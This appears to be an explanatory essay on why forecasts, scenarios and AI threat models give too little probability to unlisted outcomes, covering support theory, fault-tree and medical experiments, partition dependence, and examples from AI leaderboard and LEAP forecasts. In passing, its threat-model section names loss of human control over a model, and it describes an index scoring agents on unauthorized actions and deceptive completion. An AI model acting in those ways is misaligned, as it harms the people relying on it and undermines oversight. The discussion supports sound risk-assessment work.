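# Underweighting unlisted outcomes in AI scenario forecasts and threat models

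## What a list of outcomes leaves out

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, usually with a probability attached. AI forecasts cover questions such as which company will have the best model next year, or how far AI will have changed society by 2040. A scenario is a connected story of how events could unfold, with or without a stated probability. A well-known example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 account of very fast AI progress. A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by which route, and which safeguards apply.

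Multiple-choice questions, stories and safety documents each contain an outcome list, the set of possibilities the author names. The list is explicit in a multiple-choice question, but the reader has to infer it from a story or a safety document. The remainder is everything the list does not name. Forecasters usually write it as "other", "none of the above" or "something else", and sometimes call it the catch-all. An entrant is a country, company or group that becomes important without having been on the list. It need not be newly formed. Xiaomi, for example, sold phones for years before it built language models.

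### Adding to 100%

Suppose that the outcomes on a list exclude one another, so that at most one can happen. Write them as A₁ to Aₙ, and the remainder as R. Since R covers everything else, exactly one of the n + 1 possibilities must occur, and

P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ) + P(R) = 1.

An error in the remainder therefore also causes errors in the probabilities of the named outcomes. If a forecaster gives R 2% when the evidence supports 10%, the named outcomes get eight percentage points too many in total, and some of them will look more likely than they are.

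The simplest case is a list with an explicit "other" option. Arena (formerly LMArena) is a website that shows users answers from two anonymous AI models side by side and turns their votes into a public ranking. In November 2025, Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) asked whose model would lead that ranking a year later. The crowd's forecast at one point gave Google 41%, OpenAI 20%, xAI 14%, Anthropic 13%, a Chinese organization 10% and "Another organization" 2%. These add to 100%, and the question's rules guarantee a single winner by settling ties by score and then by number of votes. Questions about dates can also include an option for anything beyond the listed range. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asked when an AI would settle one of mathematics' Millennium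 Prize Problems, and forecasters put 7.3% on some time after January 2070, where the scale ends.

Forecasts often have no line for the remaining outcomes, so the reader has to subtract to find their probability. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects predictions from AI experts and from superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy. A sentence in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the experts' probabilities for three levels of AI's impact on society by 2040 as 35%, 24% and 11%. These add up to 70%, and the other 30% presumably belongs to levels of impact that the sentence omits, but a reader who doesn't add up the figures won't notice that it is missing.

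A forecast can also leave no room for the remainder. LEAP panelists read three scenarios for 2030, of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and estimated what share of the panel would eventually pick each one as "best matching" events. The shares add to 100% because every panelist has to pick one. The Forecasting Research Institute then presented them as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. A post on the EA Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), objected that nobody had asked the respondents for probabilities. The institute changed its wording, and a note under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) gives the new version, in which the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". The shares don't rule out a future unlike all three scenarios, since panelists would still pick the closest one, but the same numbers read as probabilities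 give that future a probability of zero.

A single scenario leaves out even more than a list does. Its author may privately think it 10% likely, yet write nothing about the outcomes that make up the other 90%.

### Surprises of other kinds

Only some of the events that people call "unforeseen" were missing from a list. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) sorts extreme surprises into three kinds: unknown unknowns, "unknown knowns" that other people knew about but the analyst did not, and events that the analyst had considered and judged too improbable to worry about. The first two kinds are unlisted from the analyst's point of view. An event of the third kind is still listed if the analyst keeps it at 1%, but if the analyst strikes it off, its probability moves into the remainder. Probabilities moved this way are easy to forget, and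 they add up. For example, thirty developers who each have a dismissible half-percent chance of winning some contest have a 15% chance between them.

Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) focus on possibilities that nobody has imagined and that therefore can't be given individual probabilities. A forecaster can still assign a probability to "something that is not on this list", which is the reason to include that line.

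Then there are listed outcomes that arrive early. LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, experts gave a median of 20.4% and superforecasters 20.5%, while the superforecaster in the title, Dan Mayland, said 40%. On Metaculus, where the AI had to work independently and the proof had to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Most forecasters had expected to wait longer. But the event was on their lists, with its own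 number beside it, and a bigger "other" line would not have helped them. (Nor have the forecasts officially failed. LEAP's question waits on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which requires two years to pass after publication.)

An outcome can be larger than expected in the same way. Mayland's median forecast was that self-driving cars would provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the expert median was 7.3%. If the figure turns out to be 20%, both forecasts will have been much too low, even though the forecasters could choose any percentage from 0 to 100.

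Distinguishing these errors matters because they need different remedies and because evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk* examined 38 questions from an earlier tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and subject experts had both underestimated AI progress. That error is real and repeated, but it concerns questions that were asked. It doesn't show whether the same people also gave too little probability to outcomes nobody asked about.

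### A contest and a threat model

The first of two examples is a forecasting question: which developer will have the top open-weight model on Arena's Text ranking on 31 December 2027? The options are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai (all Chinese) and "another developer". A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters, the numbers set by training. Other organizations can then run and modify it. Moonshot promised this for its Kimi K3, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (July 2026). Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on 22 November from 9.2 million votes but did not mark on that page which were open, so whoever resolves the question has to check which models' parameters can be downloaded. A tie in rank goes to the model with the higher score, then to the one with more votes.

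A real market on a similar question shows how much the choice of named options matters. On Manifold, where people trade on forecasts with play money, *What organization will have the top OPEN model on the Text leaderboard* stood on 30 October 2025 at 42% for Alibaba, 15% each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and 29% for "Other" (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Z.ai had no option of its own and so fell under "Other". Yet its GLM-4.6 led the open models that October with a score of 1,422, according to AIgazine's *GLM-4.6 Leads October 2025 Open Model Rankings* (2025), ahead of DeepSeek at 1,419, Alibaba at 1,418 and Moonshot at 1,417. The market's background notes list fourteen example contenders, twelve of which fell under "Other", but omit Moonshot, which had its own option.

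It is hard to say that 29% was too low. Four developers were within five points of each other, and the next, Meituan, was 19 points behind Moonshot, so something near a quarter for Z.ai was reasonable.

Adding Z.ai to the options, as the 2027 question does, removes the strongest known candidate from the remainder and leaves less obvious ones. HelloGitHub's *October 2026 LM Ranking* (2026) shows only one open model in Arena's top twenty, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in 19th place with 1,488 points. Xiaomi had no model in the open top ten a year earlier, but in November Arena scored its open-weight MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 1,466 and that model's successor, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, at 1,481. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all open-weight and came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek,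 MiniMax and Z.ai. Three of those five developers would count as "another developer". Cheap models can attract heavy use without ranking highly, but this level of use does mean that the remainder contains serious companies.

The order also has plenty of time to change. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of model capability, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023 and that no later model has led for much more than three months. The index includes closed models, and turnover alone does not favor outsiders, since first place could pass among the four named companies until 2027. But the turnover is a reason for forecasters not to rely too heavily on today's leader.

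The second example is a threat model by an imaginary AI developer. It lists four kinds of harm that the company's next model might cause: help making biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of the public, and loss of human control over the model. For each, the company describes a route to harm, a test and a safeguard, but it gives no probabilities.

The probabilities on this list need not sum to 100%, because two of the harms could happen together, or none could happen. A forecaster can fix this by asking what the first serious harm caused by the model within a year of release will be. That question has six mutually exclusive answers: the four named harms, a harm of another kind, and no serious harm. Keeping the last two separate is important because a company that combines them can report 90% for "everything else" while assigning almost no probability to harms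 it has not thought of.

Setting the remainder too low has worse consequences here than in the contest. A forecaster only loses points if a developer outside the four wins in 2027, whereas the company has no test or safeguard for a harm outside the four it lists. Safety metrics can have the same gap. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena introduced an Alignment Index in October 2026 that scores AI agents on failure signals such as unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. An agent's score would not change if it failed in a way that triggered none of these signals.

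### Two ways to show that the remainder is too small

A probability of 2% for "other" may look low, but it is sometimes right. There are two ways to check whether it is, and they test slightly different things.

A coherence test compares answers to two descriptions of the same event. For the 2027 contest, an experimenter could divide forecasters at random into two groups. One group gives a probability that "another developer" will come first. The other group is given a list of named developers instead, followed by "or any other developer apart from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai". The list could include MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan, 01.AI, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance, which all appear in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, as well as Xiaomi, Google, OpenAI and Mistral. Both groups are judging the same event, so their averages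 should match apart from chance differences. If the averages were 8% and 20% respectively, the twelve-point gap would come from the wording. Support theory, a psychological account of probability judgment, predicts that the group given the names will have the higher average. In a variant, the second group gives each name its own probability and the experimenter adds them up.

This test gives a result without waiting until 2027, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong. The short label may have made people forget Xiaomi. Or the long list of company names may have made a remote possibility seem more likely than it is, in which case 8% was right. A gap between the two answers proves they are inconsistent, but other evidence is needed to show that the remainder was too small.

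A frequency test supplies that evidence by comparing the probability given to "other" with how often "other" happens over many lists. The expected count is the sum of the probabilities. If forecasters give "other" 5% on each of 40 lists, it should happen about twice. Eight times would suggest that 5% was too low, because if 5% were right and the lists were independent, the chance of eight or more would be roughly 1 in 1,400.

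Collecting 40 lists is hard. They have to be similar, their options must have been fixed beforehand, and the tester has to count every list, including the uninteresting ones. Good Judgment Open had already asked its question about first place a year earlier, in December 2024, which makes two lists. If "other" has a 2% chance on each list, a tester would need fifty lists to expect it to occur once. The lists also need to be independent. Ten questions about the same ranking on the same day are closer to one trial than to ten, because a single unlisted entrant would change the answers to all of them.

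One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster gave unlisted outcomes too little probability. A forecaster who correctly gives them 5% on each of twenty independent lists has a 64% chance of seeing at least one occur, and someone who looks only at that occasion learns very little about the forecaster. The surprise is still some evidence. If the true figure must be either 5% or 15%, it triples the odds of 15% relative to 5%. But that holds only if the tester picked the list before knowing the result, and people rarely go back to examine a forecast when nothing unexpected happened.

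The absence of a surprise is also weak evidence about whether a forecast gave unlisted outcomes enough probability. The 2% that Good Judgment Open's crowd gave to "Another organization" looks fine in hindsight because Google, one of the named options, held first place in October 2026 and again on 22 November, on either side of the closing date. But in the November ranking, Meta, which the question did not name, had the fourth-best model, 15 points behind the leader. OpenAI and xAI, to which the crowd had given a combined 34%, had no models in the top fifteen.

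## Why omitted possibilities receive too little probability

The best-known coherence test of this kind is about cars that won't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment, which the researchers first published two years earlier. They gave students a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 delays from starting failures belonged to each branch, and their estimates had to sum to 100. Two more groups did the same with pruned trees, each missing three of the six named branches. The researchers warned all three groups that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

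Leaving a cause off a diagram doesn't make it rarer, so the probability of the missing branches should have moved to "other". Students with the full tree gave 7.8% to "other" and a combined 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief branches. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have given "other" about 47%, but they gave it 14%.

| Group, and branches missing from the pruned tree | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree: expected | "Other", pruned tree: actual | Share of removed probability that reached "other" |
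|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students; battery, fuel, other engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The rest of the removed probability went to the branches still in the diagram. For the students in the top row, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, the fuel system's from 19% to 31%, and that of other engine problems from 8% to 12%. These shares stayed in roughly the same proportion to one another, so checking only whether the battery still outranked the fuel system would not have revealed the error.

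The mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, did better than the students, but they still assigned less than half of the removed probability to "other". Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the 41% is a rough figure. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, which compares experts with laymen, people who knew more about the subject were also less biased but still adjusted too little for the missing categories.

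In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. Similarly, a company that leaves a route to harm out of its threat model may underestimate the total probability of serious harm. In a contest forecast, by contrast, omitting a contestant only shifts probability to the others, because someone has to win.

The "expected" figures in the table come from the answers of people who saw the full tree. Nobody counted real breakdowns, so the experiment shows that the groups' answers were inconsistent with each other, and the full-tree group could have been further from the truth.

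Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the shortfall. The first was availability, the tendency to judge how likely a cause is by how easily examples come to mind, and a label like "all other problems" brings few to mind. The second was ambiguity, since people may file a cause under a named branch when the researcher meant it for "other". This can happen with open-weight models. If a small company retrains a DeepSeek model and tops the ranking, one forecaster might count that as a win for DeepSeek and another as a win for "another developer". The third was credibility, since people may assume that whoever drew the tree wouldn't have left out anything big.

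Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and separately watched people think up causes and sort them into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it wherever causes or categories were unclear. Participants had definite ideas about what makes a fault tree credible, but credibility explained none of the shortfall in the probability they gave to omitted causes. This weakens the defense that the students were sensibly treating the diagram as information about which causes are common.

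### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. A description's support, written s, is the strength of evidence that a person feels for it. When exactly one of two descriptions, H and A, must be true, the judged probability of H is its share of the support:

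P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)].

When a forecaster has to divide 100% among several options, the natural method is to give each option its share of the total support. Suppose the question is which developer will have the top open-weight model in 2027, with invented support values of 3 each for DeepSeek and Alibaba, 2 each for Moonshot and Z.ai, and 2 for "another developer". The total is 12, so "another developer" gets 2/12, or 17%. Now suppose the last option instead reads "Xiaomi, Tencent, MiniMax, Google or any other developer", and its parts have a combined support of 4.5. The total rises to 14.5, and this option gets 31%. DeepSeek drops from 25% to 21%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about DeepSeek.

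The theory's central assumption, the unpacking principle, is that more detail generally raises support. The names may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or give more weight to ones they already had in mind. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, write the assumption as a pair of inequalities. If A is a broad description and A₁ and A₂ are its parts, then

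s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The left-hand inequality compares two wordings of a single question, one that names the parts and one that doesn't. The right-hand inequality concerns asking about each part separately and adding up the answers. Either can produce subadditivity, in which people judge a whole less likely than its parts taken together, but the evidence is much stronger for adding up separate answers.

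With only two possibilities, H and A, the theory predicts no gap, because their judged probabilities have the same denominator and so add to 100%. With three or more, a person judging DeepSeek's chances compares it with "everyone else", and that group has less support than its members would have in total if considered separately. Each developer gets this advantage when it is the one being judged, so people's answers for all the developers add to more than 100%.

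In Brenner and Koehler's simple model of the discount, the support for the bundle is the combined support of its members multiplied by a weight of 1 − βs(H), where s(H) is the support for the option being judged and β is a positive number. People therefore discount the rivals more when the option they are judging has more support. If β is 0.1, someone judging DeepSeek gives its rivals a weight of 0.7. The rivals' 9 points of support count as 6.3, and DeepSeek gets a probability of 32% instead of 25%. When the five options are judged one at a time, their probabilities total about 125%.

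Suppose good news then doubles the support for all five. Their chances relative to one another shouldn't change, but in this model DeepSeek's figure rises to 45% and the total to 166%. Experimenters found this enhancement effect using an invented murder with five suspects. The judged probabilities of guilt added up to more when the description contained stronger evidence against every suspect.

Brenner and Koehler suggest why this might happen. Someone judging a strong incumbent's chances in an election may ask why the incumbent could lose, without considering why each challenger could win. The same could easily happen with a leading AI developer, since news coverage provides much more evidence about the leaders than about anyone else.

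### Physicians and search planners

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory on doctors and medical students. They described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford and told them that she had only one condition. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also included appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease. On the short list, "none of the above" got an average of 50%. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together got 69%, and gastroenteritis got 16%, compared with 31% on the short list.

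The longer list may have reminded some doctors of diagnoses they had missed, but probably few of them had forgotten appendicitis. Partition dependence, the bias towards giving each option on a list an equal probability, could also explain part of the gap.

People can give an unmentioned possibility too little probability even when they haven't forgotten it. Redelmeier and colleagues told 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University about a 67-year-old farmer in hospital with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, leaving hospital but dying within a year, living for one to ten years, or living longer than that. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Physicians know that patients sometimes live for five years, so the extra 64 points must come largely from attention to whichever period the question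 mentioned.

Among 149 medical students in Toronto, one half gave the farmer a 78% chance of surviving the hospital stay and the other half gave a 21% chance of dying during it. The total was 99%, close to the 100% that support theory predicts for a question with only two possible answers. If people simply inflated the probability of whatever they were asked about, this total should also have been above 100%.

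The effect also extended to decisions. Another 148 students read about a woman with lupus who was taking long-term steroids and had a fever and a headache. All of them read that many diagnoses were possible. Half of the students saw sinusitis as the only example, and 20% of that group recommended a CT scan of the head. The rest also saw a brain infection, bleeding around the brain and two other serious conditions as examples, and 32% of them recommended the scan. Any of the students could have thought of those conditions unaided.

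When someone goes missing in the woods, search planners divide the search area into segments and assign a probability to each. They also assign a probability to the "rest of the world", the chance that the person is outside the search area. In *Cognition in the woods*, Hill (2012) showed 32 experienced planners a map and told them about a fictional deer hunter who hadn't come back. The search area covered 29 square kilometers, with water along most of its edge. The planners initially gave an average of 80% to the search area and 17% to the rest of the world.

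Half of them then judged five segments inside the area, one by one, while the others judged five routes by which the hunter could have left it. Afterwards everyone gave the two overall probabilities again. The planners who judged the routes had first given the rest of the world 19%. Their probabilities for the five routes totaled 72%, yet their second overall answer was 22%. The planners who judged the segments went from 16% to 14%.

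The difference between the groups' changes was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 planners raised their probability for the side they had examined in detail. Subadditivity was far more common, with 25 of the 32 giving separate answers that added up to more than their original figure for the whole. More experienced planners raised their figure after unpacking more often than less experienced ones (8 of 16 compared with 3 of 16), although that difference could be due to chance.

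Splitting up a low "other" may not give a reliable correction. The planners' probabilities for the separate exits added up to 72%, but when the same planners reconsidered the overall probability, minutes apart, they gave 22%. Some may have misread the questions about exits as "if the hunter left, was it by this route?", and answers to that should total 100%. Because the hunter was fictional, there is no way to tell whether 22% was too low or 72% far too high.

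Hill has a practical reason to suspect that planners assign too little probability to places outside the search area. In a 1997 manual, Hill wrote that searches most often drag on because the person has left the area and the planners have been slow to look beyond it. Planners also make the opposite mistake. Searchers often walk past the person they are looking for, so a planner who assigns too much probability to places outside the search area may abandon the right area too soon.

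### When examples lower a probability

Adding up separate answers usually gives a larger total. Putting examples inside a single question is less predictable, and sometimes lowers the answer.

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 British and American students short descriptions, such as one of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals. One group judged how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets. A second group's question included a typical example, "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and a third group's included an untypical one, "horses or some other types of pets". All three questions describe the same event. Across the descriptions, the average judgment was 56% for the plain question, 57% with typical examples, and 45% with untypical ones.

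Psychologists call this last result superadditivity, and it contradicts the unpacking principle. Hadjichristidis and colleagues argue that people interpret a broad category narrowly, by thinking of its typical members. Mentioning a typical example adds nothing, because people were already thinking of it, while an untypical one takes the place of better candidates. Two other groups spent a minute memorizing a list that included the typical or untypical examples, then answered the plain question, and both averaged 55%. So memorizing horses beforehand made no difference unless the question also mentioned them, which counts against the idea that unpacking works only by reminding people of examples.

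In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) also found that listing typical examples of an event didn't change how likely people thought it was, while listing untypical examples made it seem less likely. For instance, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". In *Unpacking Unpacking* (2011), Redden and Frederick found in six studies that extra detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when the details already came to mind easily. They think longer descriptions are harder to process, and people take this difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable.

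These findings cast serious doubt on the left-hand inequality as a general rule. Hadjichristidis and colleagues point out that even Rottenstreich and Tversky, who supported it, observed the effect in only two of the three cases where they had predicted it. In one of those two, which involved a criminal trial, people gave a higher probability to "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to the trial not ending in a guilty verdict. That makes sense if many of them had forgotten about hung juries. Unpacking seems to raise a probability when it mentions a plausible possibility that people had missed.

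The mix of examples also affects the probability people assign. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, asked how likely a randomly chosen Italian businessman was to visit a European city in the next month. Some people read a description with similar examples, "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city", and others read one with diverse examples, "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city". In four experiments with 1,115 participants, diverse examples produced higher probabilities overall than similar ones. In an initial study with 86 of those participants, descriptions without examples produced probabilities in between.

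A forecaster could therefore get very different answers to the question about the 2027 contest by choosing which developers to name, even though the event stays the same. "Baichuan, 01.AI or any other developer" might well receive a lower probability than "another developer" if forecasters see those two companies as long shots. "Xiaomi, Google, Mistral or any other developer" would probably receive a higher one because it names stronger candidates from three continents.

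### Noise as a rival explanation

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain subadditivity without supposing that people neglect anything. In their model, people estimate a probability by going through remembered cases and counting those that fit. Each time they check a case, there is a small chance, d, that they misread it. Misreadings go both ways, but when an event is rare there are far more non-examples to mistake for examples than the reverse. If the estimate without noise would be P, the average estimate with noise is

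P + d − 2dP.

The average estimate is too high when P is below 50% and too low when P is above it. If "another developer" has a 10% chance and d is 5%, the average estimate will be 14%. If forecasters instead judge five separate parts of that remainder, noise affects each estimate separately, and the total averages 34%. In general, the estimates for n parts add up to (n − 1)d more than the estimate for the whole, which here is 20 points. For two outcomes that cover everything, the errors cancel and the total is 100%, which matches the Toronto students' answers.

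Support theory and the noise model thus predict much the same pattern but have opposite implications for the remainder. Forecasters who read support theory usually conclude that the short label "other" receives too little probability, but in the noise example it already receives too much, and unpacking it increases the error.

Costello and Watts have good evidence that noise contributes to bias in probability estimates. For any two events A and B, probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equals zero. People's estimates of all four terms are typically biased, but the noise model predicts that the biases cancel in this sum. In two experiments, the average sums were very close to zero, which would be an odd coincidence if people used an unrelated rule of thumb for each estimate.

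But noise alone can't account for the Tel Aviv prognoses. The model's average estimate can never fall below d, even for an impossible event. Since the physicians gave an average of 14% to dying in hospital, d can't have been much more than 14%. For four outcomes that cover every possibility, the model's total is 100% + 2d, so noise could explain a total of at most about 128%. The physicians' total was 164%, with a 95% confidence interval from 134% to 194%.

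The model also predicts the same average estimate for an event however someone describes it, because the wording doesn't change how many remembered cases a person misreads. It therefore can't explain why tarantulas and horses produced different answers, or why naming a brain infection led more students to recommend a scan. Most likely, noise inflates almost any total people reach by adding many small estimates, and attention and forgetting have additional effects.

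### Comparisons with real frequencies

Of the studies of doctors, mechanics and search planners, only the one on heart attacks compared estimates with real-world frequencies. Each of the four groups of Tel Aviv physicians gave its assigned outcome a higher probability than the frequency reported in the medical literature. The comparison is rough, because the published figures came from a community-wide study and the patient had none of several warning signs, such as low blood pressure. Still, the four outcomes cover everything that could happen to the patient, so their true probabilities must add to 100%, and the physicians' answers, which totaled 164%, were too high on balance.

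This makes a total above 100% stronger evidence than a gap between a short label and a long one. The 50% and 69% for the actress's other diagnoses could both have been too high, but the Tel Aviv physicians, as a group, must have given too much probability to the outcome they were asked about and too little to everything else. The Tel Aviv result applies most directly to forecasts of a single outcome, such as whether DeepSeek will win. It applies less directly to forecasts with an explicit "other" line, because the forecaster has to look at that line.

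Slovic and colleagues also describe judgments they could check, which show how estimates can go wrong after unpacking. College students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They tended to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. Botulism killed about two people a year, but the typical estimate was 183. Tornadoes killed 99, and the typical estimate was 564. Diabetes killed about 39,000, and the typical estimate was under 1,500.

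People overestimated dramatic causes of death relative to dull ones, and their estimates closely followed how many deaths from each cause newspapers reported. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. An "everything else" category can contain both dramatic and dull possibilities. If it includes something common but dull, forecasters will probably give the category too little probability, but if they split it into twenty remote possibilities and judge each one separately, the total could easily be several times too high.

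## Dividing the outcomes so that the remainder can be judged

Adding options to a question can raise the probability people assign to an event, even when the new options don't remind them of anything they had overlooked. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people who face a list start by giving every option the same probability, adjust for what they know, and stop adjusting too soon. The starting point, which they call the ignorance prior, is 20% with five options and 50% with two. The probability people assign to an event therefore depends on how the question divides the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence.

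One of their five studies involved members of the Decision Analysis Society, who research or practice decision-making professionally. A chapter by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb in Zwick and Rapoport's *Experimental Business Research* (2005) gives the details. The members assigned probabilities to ranges for the society's size in five years. Half saw four ranges up to 1,000 members and a single range for "more than 1,000". The other half saw one range for 1,000 or fewer and four ranges above it. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

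Business students also leaned toward equal division when they judged stock indexes, and more so for the index they said they knew less about. They estimated the chance that Jakarta's index would end the year at 4,000 or below. One version of the question listed that range as one of four options, and the other split it into three of the four. The median answers were 25% and 75%, exactly what equal division gives, and the median student rated their own knowledge of the index at zero out of ten. For the American NASDAQ index, where the median rating was seven, the median answers were 25% and 50%.

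Forgetting can't easily explain these results, since anyone who reads "more than 1,000" knows that it includes 1,300. In another study, Fox and Clemen separated reminders from extra options more directly by asking for the chance that a school other than Wharton would top *Business Week*'s next ranking of business schools. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford inside that single option did not raise its probability, but giving each school its own option raised the total. In the question about open-weight models, mentioning Xiaomi inside "another developer" may do little if forecasters already have Xiaomi in mind, but giving it a separate option would probably still raise the combined figure.

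### How strong the pull is

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model such judgments as a mixture of equal division and the evidence. In its simplest form, for a question with n options,

judged probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × s,

where s is the share that the evidence supports and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on equal division. Suppose that the evidence supports 35% for "another developer" and that w is 0.4. With five options (the four named companies and "another developer"), the forecaster gives 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 35% = 29%. If the question has only two options, "one of these four" and "another developer", the answer is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 35% = 41%. The event is the same in both versions, yet the first answer is six points too low and the second six points too high.

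The pull toward equal division therefore inflates a remainder whose correct probability is below 1/n and shrinks one whose correct probability is above 1/n. If the evidence supported only 5% for "another developer", the forecaster with five options would say 11%.

The size of w in practice is much less settled. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) reports changing people's answers without showing them any list. Students gave a median of 30% when asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, but 15% when asked for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hotter, or it isn't) and the second suggests seven.

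Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the five original studies with 603 Americans, using preregistered methods and analysis. They found the effect in most of the probability questions, but it was usually smaller than in the original. For both their study and Fox and Clemen's, w is roughly the difference between two versions' answers divided by the difference between their equal shares. The first three rows below use medians from Fox and Clemen's studies, and the other five use means from the replication.

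| Event | Equal share in each version | Judged probability in each version | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 20%, 80% | 12%, 27% | 0.25 |
| NASDAQ index ends at 4,000 or below | 25%, 75% | 25%, 50% | 0.50 |
| Jakarta index ends at 4,000 or below | 25%, 75% | 25%, 75% | 1.00 |
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 14%, 50% | 27%, 32% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a lacrosse scoring title | 14%, 50% | 25%, 28% | 0.08 |
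| IBM rises most among 30 stocks | 3%, 50% | 18%, 20% | 0.04 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50%, 71% | 57%, 67% | 0.47 |
| An applicant gets a job offer | 10%, 50% | 48%, 60% | 0.31 |

With implied weights running from almost nothing to 1, no standard correction will suit every question. Ding and Feldman found no reliable difference at all for the IBM question. Nor did the wording affect a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if IBM rose most: 21% took the gamble under one wording and 24% under the other, compared with 23% and 11% in the original. (The original experimenters paid some participants according to their choices, while everyone in the replication received a fixed fee.)

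An explicit list probably has a stronger effect than these weak results suggest. A change of wording only hints at a way of dividing the possibilities, and people can ignore the hint. In the replication, a third of those whose wording suggested two possibilities for Sunday still answered within five points of one in seven. Someone who has to fill in five boxes has less freedom to divide the possibilities differently.

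Equal division also doesn't fully explain the probability people give the remainder, as the car fault tree shows. Students who saw all seven branches gave "other" 7.8%. Since w/7 can't exceed that figure, the weight w they put on equal division was at most 0.55. With that weight, students whose tree lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief should still have given "other" at least 29%, but they gave it 14%. Equal division can account for only about half of the missing probability, and overlooked causes could explain much of the rest.

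The Good Judgment Open crowd that gave "Another organization" 2% is a more extreme case. That question had six options, so the equal share was 17%, and a forecast of 2% means the crowd's w was at most 0.12. If 2% was too low, the cause was something other than equal division.

### Prediction markets

Trading does not seem to remove the bias, even though anyone who spots a badly priced contract can profit from it. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, found signs of partition dependence in all four kinds of market they studied.

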